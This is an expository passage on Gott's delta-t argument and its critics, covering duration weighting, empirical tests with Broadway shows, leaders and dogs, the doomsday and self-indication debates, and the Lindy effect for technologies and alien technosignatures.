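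Monton and Kierland admit that these cases are far-fetched, and think it more realistic that information about starting times would make the weighting more complicated than a factor of T. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi 2024) works out an example for signals from technology elsewhere in the galaxy, which astronomers can detect only while the signals are passing the Earth. If signals have begun at a steady rate through the galaxy's history, the chance of detecting one is proportional to how long it lasts. Under a prior of 1/T³ with a minimum of one year, 95% of all signals last less than about 4.5 years, while 95% of detected signals last less than 20 years. If starting times are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that far more of them are recent, the weighting is weaker and depends on how far away astronomers can look.

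But a weaker weighting doesn't by itself spoil the cancellation. Suppose that for the past hour ten eruptions of each kind have begun every minute, instead of one. Now 600 short eruptions and 1,140 long ones are in progress, so the weighting favors the long kind by only 1.9 to 1. But ten short and ten long eruptions began 10 minutes ago, so a reading of 10 minutes still brings the odds back to even. The recent burst changes both the weighting and the likelihood, and Monton and Kierland overlook this when they change only one.

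Caves had already derived the posterior in 2000 without using the spread of starting times. Someone who knows when a process began and finds it still going simply removes the durations it has outlived. This requires only that the time when a process begins be unrelated to how long it lasts. Caves gives human lifespans as an exception, since they depend on the century of birth. The park where every eruption is in progress now is another, because any eruption that began long ago must be a long one. (Starting times matter in a different way to someone who wants to estimate w(T) itself from the ages of many processes in progress, and Quiggin notes that this requires assumptions about entry rates.)

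The same test applies to Monton and Kierland's suggestion that the 1/T likelihood may fail because a visitor might be more likely to encounter a process at some stages of its life than at others. If "stage" means age, the cancellation still holds. Suppose that guides prefer new eruptions, so visitors are five times as likely to see one in its first half hour. The one short and one long eruption that are 10 minutes old are still equally likely to be seen, so the odds remain even. If "stage" means a fraction of the total life, the reply succeeds. Suppose that geysers roar during the last quarter of an eruption and that the visitor follows the noise. If the eruption is 50 minutes old, it must be a short one, because a 10-hour eruption would not yet be roaring.

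Monton and Kierland find it somewhat ironic that critics of Gott's a priori reasoning rely on a priori assumptions of their own, which empirical information can overturn. They are right that it can, but only if the information connects how long a process lasts with when it began or how the observer came upon it.

### What removing short durations does to a forecast

According to Monton and Kierland, Caves and Olum hold that present age gives no information about future duration once the weighting is included. Olum makes the weaker claim that we learn nothing from the past lifetime except that the total lifetime must be at least as long. That exception is enough to produce a Gott-like shift when the death rate is falling, because removing the durations below tp leads to the same survival formula as before. Neither Olum nor Monton and Kierland draw this conclusion, but it follows from the posterior.

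Caves's figures for the journal *Nature* are another example. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gives it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves puts the chance at 13% if the death rate is a constant one in 60 per year, and at 31% if the rate falls as a periodical ages, because "success begets success". With the same falling death rate, a ten-year-old journal would have about a 12% chance of lasting another 123 years. The older journal is more likely to last that long, even though Caves includes the duration weighting and rejects Gott's numbers.

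The death rate of an individual process does not have to fall, as the mixture of short-lived and long-lived processes showed. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, extends this to rising death rates, provided we are uncertain how high they are. Monton and Kierland can therefore defend their thesis without defeating the Caves–Olum objection. They need their first reply only for defending Gott's formula.

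### Plays, leaders and dogs

Gott often cites the formula's record as evidence for it. To explain why this record doesn't support individual predictions, Caves distinguishes between a process whose age is unknown and one whose age is known.

Suppose again that every eruption lasts 12 minutes. Half of all visitors arrive in the first six minutes, so half of them see an eruption that will last at least as long again as it already has. Gott's rule is correct for the visitors as a group, and would be for any other distribution of durations. But a visitor must read the stopwatch to turn the rule into a prediction in minutes, and that prediction is always right for readings below six minutes and always wrong for readings above six. The 50% success rate is an average over these two groups, so we can't infer from it whether the rule works for a reading of 10.

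Gott's two largest tests are of this overall kind. On 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared in *Nature*, 44 plays and musicals were open on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95% limits, and the other four had passed their lower limits. On the same day in 1993, 313 heads of state and government were in power. If we assume, as Gott does, that no leader stays in office past the age of 100, then by July 2003 the formula's predictions were correct for 295 leaders and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.6%, with one case undecided. Since Gott included every play and every leader regardless of age, these results mainly show that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day for plays and governments.

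Olum comes closer to a test at known ages, using Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. The most common running times were between 50 and 100 days. Beyond that peak, and excluding a few very long runs, the density of running times fell roughly as 1/T^1.7. This is close to the 1/T² that Gott's rule requires over all processes, which explains why the rule did well for established shows. By the formula above, with k = 0.7, an established show has an even chance of running for another 1.7 times its present age. The rule did badly for new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but the figure from the data is 78%. (Olum writes 44 days, but the calculation uses four.) Few of the shows in Gott's sample were that new.

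Caves proposed a more direct test. In December 1999 he compiled a notarized list of 24 dogs belonging to members of his physics department, and chose the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gives each an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favor. By that rule, Gott's expected gain was $3,000, and his chance of losing money overall was 11%. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) reported that Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets". Gott also called the bet biased and predicted that the 95% formula would succeed for about 95% of the full list. All six dogs had died by June 2008, before any could have reached twice its 1999 age, so Caves would have won $6,000.

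In 2007 Gott defended the refusal. All 24 dogs had outlived their lower limits by April 2000, and only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any prospect of exceeding their upper limits, so he expected at least 22 successes. He argued that the formula should work for a random dog but not for a group chosen for being the youngest or the oldest, since these dogs are special by definition. This condition is reasonable for a test across all ages, but by setting it Gott concedes Caves's point, because an owner who knows that a dog is 12 also knows that it is old for a dog. Gott could make the same exception for an old play or an old government, but he has published forecasts for individual cases without checking whether they were old for their kind.

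Gott cites Monton and Kierland twice in that paper. He first cites them after discussing dogs, but they give him little support there because they would not apply the rule to something whose usual lifespan everybody knows. He later cites the geyser example against Caves and Buch, and reports them correctly.

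## What the argument says about the future of humanity and technology

Nobody has records of how long intelligent species last or how long they keep flying in space, and Gott thinks his formula may be the best available guide in such cases. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. Dividing by 39 gives about 5,100 years and multiplying by 39 gives 7.8 million, so the formula gives our species a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Human spaceflight was 32 years old when Gott published in 1993, and the same calculation gives it a 95% chance of lasting between 10 months and 1,248 years from then. It passed the lower limit in 1994, and people are still flying in space. The formula gave it a chance of just under one half of lasting this long.

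Gott concludes from the two forecasts that colonizing space is urgent. His rule puts the chance that our species will die out in the next century at only about 1 in 2,000. But it also gave the space program of 1993 a 76% chance of ending within a century, so we could easily lose the means of leaving the Earth long before we need it. In 2007 Gott proposed founding a self-supporting colony of eight people on Mars within 45 years, which was then the age of human spaceflight. The plan requires landing about 500 tons of people and supplies. In the previous 45 years, NASA had launched enough weight into orbit to land about 2,100 tons on Mars.

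Most of this case for settling a second planet does not depend on the formula. A second planet would protect us against some catastrophes, and governments do abandon expensive projects, as Gott shows with the Chinese voyages to Africa. The formula adds only the deadline, which is only as reliable as the assumption that 2006 was a random moment in the history of spaceflight.

In 1997, Gott considered whether recent discoveries make our time special, since genetic engineering and computers might lead to new intelligent species, including machines. He replied that if a discovery of our century guaranteed our lineage a billion-year future, nearly all observers in that lineage would live after the discovery. We should then ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" This reply goes beyond the delta-t argument because it compares numbers of observers instead of lengths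 of time. It is closer to the doomsday argument of the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie.

### The Carter–Leslie argument

The Carter–Leslie argument starts from birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births. About 60 billion people had been born when Olum wrote in 2000. Suppose the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. After considering wars, asteroids and other hazards, you give the smaller total a 5% chance. If you are in effect a random member of the human race, you are 1,000 times as likely to have your birth rank if the total is 200 billion. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of the smaller total then rises from 5% to 98%.

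Monton and Kierland point out that the Carter–Leslie argument works with any prior and always shifts it toward earlier extinction, whereas Gott's argument supplies the prior itself. Under Gott's argument, two people who agree on humanity's age must therefore make the same forecast, whatever they thought before. This can make a pessimist more hopeful, since someone who sees almost no chance of humanity reaching the age of one million years would have to raise that chance to one in five.

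The two arguments do share a step. In the Bayesian version of Gott's rule, the likelihood of 1/T also favors an earlier end, and Gott accepts that people who combine this likelihood with their own estimates will become more pessimistic. His forecast can still reassure a pessimist because the Jeffreys prior gives much weight to very long durations.

In 2009, Ronald Pisaturo objected in the journal *Philosophy of Science* that doomsday arguments confuse total duration with future duration. In the example, the 5% came from a survey of present hazards, so it is an estimate of how long humanity will last from now on, but the likelihood depends on how many people there will ever be. Suppose an engineer inspects a geyser that has been erupting for 10 minutes and gives it a 5% chance of stopping within the hour. If the engineer already knew how long it had been erupting, checking the stopwatch again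 is no reason to raise that estimate. A defender of Carter and Leslie could reply that people who estimate the risk of an asteroid impact do not consider their own birth rank, so they still have this evidence to take into account. Even if birth rank is new evidence, something else may cancel its effect.

### The self-indication assumption

According to the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Olum uses this assumption against the doomsday argument. If there will be 200 trillion people instead of 200 billion, there are 1,000 times as many people you could be. This multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000, and your birth rank then divides them by 1,000, so the probability of early extinction returns to 5%. Duration weighting cancels the likelihood in the same way in the geyser case.

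Olum defends the assumption with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is in a numbered room, and you find that yours is one of the first ten. Leslie and Bostrom would put the probability of heads at 50% before you saw the number and 99% afterward. Olum would put it at 1% before you saw the number and 50% afterward.

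To decide between these answers, Olum replaces God with an experimenter who takes subjects from a large pool. If she picks them at random, being picked is evidence for tails, and Olum's answer is right. If she is certain to include you however the coin lands, Leslie and Bostrom are right. Olum thinks our existence is like the random case, because everyone in the rooms should be able to use the same reasoning, and they can't all have been guaranteed a place. Olum adds that the doomsday argument implies that people have strange powers of prediction. A gambler who plans to spend her winnings on space colonies, which would greatly increase the number of future people, would have to believe that she was likely to lose even with fair dice.

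Bostrom's main counterexample to the self-indication assumption is known as the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test two theories that they consider equally likely, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary, because the assumption already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as probable.

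Monton (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, replies that the philosopher has overlooked the second half of the calculation. Bostrom supposes that nobody in the story knows their birth rank, so nothing cancels the preference for more observers. But Monton shows that other facts can cancel it just as birth rank would. His example is being alone in a particular office in Kentucky for one minute on August 15, 2001. Exactly one person fits this description, however many people there will ever be, so the chance of being that person falls as the total rises. The philosopher could use a similar fact and would then get even odds.

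Monton's reply works only if both theories predict the same number of observers in the philosopher's position. A theory that implies a trillion times as many civilizations like ours may also imply a trillion times as many observers in that position, in which case the self-indication assumption would still favor it. Bostrom's objection therefore still applies in cosmology, but not to a choice between a short and a long future for a single species.

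Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) also challenges the claim that the self-indication assumption cancels the doomsday argument. It reformulates the argument by averaging over the ways observers could be distributed in space. In this version, favoring a larger total number of observers does not change the number to expect locally, so the doomsday argument holds with or without the assumption.

The dispute also matters for Gott's forecast about humanity. Humanity, unlike the visit to Berlin, seems to meet Bostrom's condition for using Gott's method, because no human could have made an observation before humanity began. But if Olum is right, you might never have existed, and you were more likely to exist if humanity lasts a long time. Monton and Kierland leave this question open. They don't endorse a forecast of doom, and they complain that discussions of Gott that consider only doom make the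 merits of the general argument harder to see.

### Monton and Roush's objections

Monton and Roush made four objections to the forecast for humanity. The 2006 paper directly answers only one of them, that some versions conflict with Bayesian updating. Its answer is the calculation for the visitor who waits beside the geyser.

Monton and Roush also objected that Gott has no right to assume that the human race will end, because the fraction tp/T is meaningless if T is infinite. Gott answered in 1997 that if intelligent life from Earth lasted forever, it would be very special for us to observe it while it is so much younger than the universe. This answer relies on the sampling assumption that the objection questions. Monton and Kierland have a better answer, though they don't present it as a reply to Monton and Roush. The sun will not last forever, which arguably sets an upper limit on how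 long any process on Earth can last. This limit would not apply to people who had left the solar system, but it shows how a Bayesian can use evidence to justify ruling out an infinite future.

Another objection was that the predictions are weaker than they seem. The predicted range for humanity is wide, with an upper limit about 1,500 times the lower one, and the 2006 paper does not narrow it.

Finally, Monton and Roush called the argument self-refuting. A familiar form of this charge applies the rule to the argument itself. Gott's argument was eight years old in 2001, so the rule gave it a 97.5% chance of disappearing within 312 years. The same rule gives humanity a 97.5% chance of surviving for more than 5,100 years, so anyone who accepts the argument should expect people to give it up long before humanity ends. This is awkward for the argument but does not refute it, because people can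 give up a sound argument. Monton and Kierland do not discuss the objection, but they could say that we know too much about the fate of philosophical arguments to start from the Jeffreys prior.

### Does humanity have a known time scale?

Gott's numbers apply only if we have no useful information about how long humanity is likely to last, yet Gott himself gives figures for mammal species, which last 2 million years on average and have a risk of extinction that doesn't change with age. The table compares Gott's forecast with the one based on mammals.

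| | Gott's rule | Typical mammal species |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for future duration | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 50,000 to 7.4 million years |
| Even chance of lasting another | 200,000 years | 1.4 million years |
| Chance of extinction within 5,000 years | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| Chance of extinction within 200,000 years | 50% | 10% |

Only the upper limits of the two intervals are close, and that is a coincidence, though Gott finds the similarity sobering. If our species were 20,000 years old, Gott's upper limit would fall to 780,000 years while the mammal figure stayed the same. The forecasts differ much more in the nearer future, where Gott's rule makes extinction five to ten times as likely as the mammal figures do. By Monton and Kierland's standard, a person who thinks of humans as ordinary mammals should use the mammal figures, and humanity's age then makes no difference to the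 forecast.

Humans may be too unusual for these figures to apply, since no other mammal lives on every continent or has nuclear weapons, but those differences are also evidence about how long we will last. Brett Bellmore, commenting on Weatherson's blog post, observed that biology, geology and much else bear on the question. We don't know how to combine them into a calculation, but we still have relevant knowledge, unlike the visitor who knows nothing about geysers.

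We can still learn something about particular hazards from humanity's age. Pisaturo showed that Gott's formula is equivalent to Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, and Ord explains the connection with an urn. Somebody draws balls from it, putting each one back, and the first n are all white. If every proportion of black balls was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least m more white balls in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When n is large, the second chance is almost exactly n/(n + m), which is Gott's rule.

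If every century carries the same unknown risk of extinction, then after humanity has survived 2,000 centuries, the chance of extinction in the next one is about 1 in 2,000. This is a reasonable rough estimate for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have threatened humans throughout that time. It is almost useless for nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945. We could instead apply Gott's rule to the 81 years in which humans have lived with these weapons, which would give that period an even chance of ending within another 81 years. But it could end in disarmament as well as in extinction, and we cannot use the rule to work out which is more likely.

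The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of starting point. If your birth rank is typical, there is an even chance that at least another 60 billion people will be born, which would take about 460 years at the present rate of about 130 million births a year. The same rule applied to time gives an even chance of at least another 200,000 years. The estimates differ because the population has grown so much that a random human and a random year in human history are very different samples, and the temporal Copernican principle does not determine which to use.

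### Technologies and the Lindy effect

We can check some of the forecasts about technologies. In July 2007, Weatherson mocked Gott's rule by offering bets against it. The World Wide Web was about 15 years old, so the rule gave it less than an even chance of surviving until around 2025. The iPhone had been on sale for about three weeks, so the rule gave it an even chance of lasting another three weeks.

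Weatherson would have won both bets, but the iPhone result is stronger evidence against the rule. Under the rule, the web had about a 45% chance of reaching 2025, so its survival is not very surprising. For the iPhone, the upper limit of the 95% interval was 117 weeks, which ended in the autumn of 2009. Apple still sells iPhones in 2026, an outcome that had about a 0.3% chance under the rule.

One reader objected that July 2007 was a special moment for the iPhone, like a wedding, and Weatherson partly accepted this. Monton and Kierland could treat the iPhone as they treat the one-minute-old marriage, since everyone knew that a large company would not withdraw a major new product within weeks. They also concede that in practice we often, and perhaps always, know more than a process's age. Their thesis is consistent with this because it allows other priors, but Gott's numbers then apply to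 very few technologies.

The iPhone also shows how much the prediction depends on what we count as the process. Apple stopped selling the original model in 2008, about a year after its launch and well within Gott's limits. The product line has lasted much longer, and smartphones were already more than a decade old in 2007.

Writers on technology often use the term "Lindy effect" for a tendency of older things to last longer. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen that was the setting for an anecdote about comedians' careers. The essayist Nassim Taleb later applied it to everything without a natural limit to its lifespan. In Taleb's example, a book that has been in print for 40 years can be expected to stay in print for another 40.

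Ord points out that expecting a 40-year-old book to last another 40 years could mean two things. If the *median* future duration always equals the present age, the result is Gott's rule, and the book has an even chance of lasting another 40 years. If instead the *mean* equals the age, as Mandelbrot and Taleb say, its chance is only one in four, because a few very long-lived books raise the average. In the broad sense, the Lindy effect is a Gott-like shift that follows no particular formula.

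Ord also explains that the effect fades if we know that a technology's risk of disappearing cannot fall below some minimum. We eventually learn nothing new from the technology's age, as in the mixture of short-lived and long-lived processes.

Balbi and Grimaldi apply the Lindy effect to technology on other planets. Transmitters use energy for as long as they run, so long-lived ones should be rarer, but a civilization that has kept one running for a long time has probably solved the problems involved. They show that the likely lifetime of the first source astronomers detect depends on how quickly the number of sources falls as their lifetime increases. Astronomers have generally expected that source to be very long-lived, because such sources are easier to find. But if the density of lifetimes falls faster than 1/T², as the mean version of the Lindy effect requires, the first source detected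 may well be short-lived.

Gott's rule falls exactly on the boundary, since it corresponds to a density of 1/T² over all processes. With Balbi and Grimaldi's limits of one year and one billion years, and signals starting at a steady rate, 95% of all signals would last less than 20 years, but 95% of detected signals would last less than about 350 million years. A slightly steeper density would make the second figure far lower, and there are no data on alien transmitters to show which density is right.

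A technology can also last for a much longer or shorter time than its makers. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) treats the two lifetimes separately, because an abandoned structure may remain detectable long after its builders are extinct. Gott fears that humans might instead survive for thousands of years after their last spaceflight.
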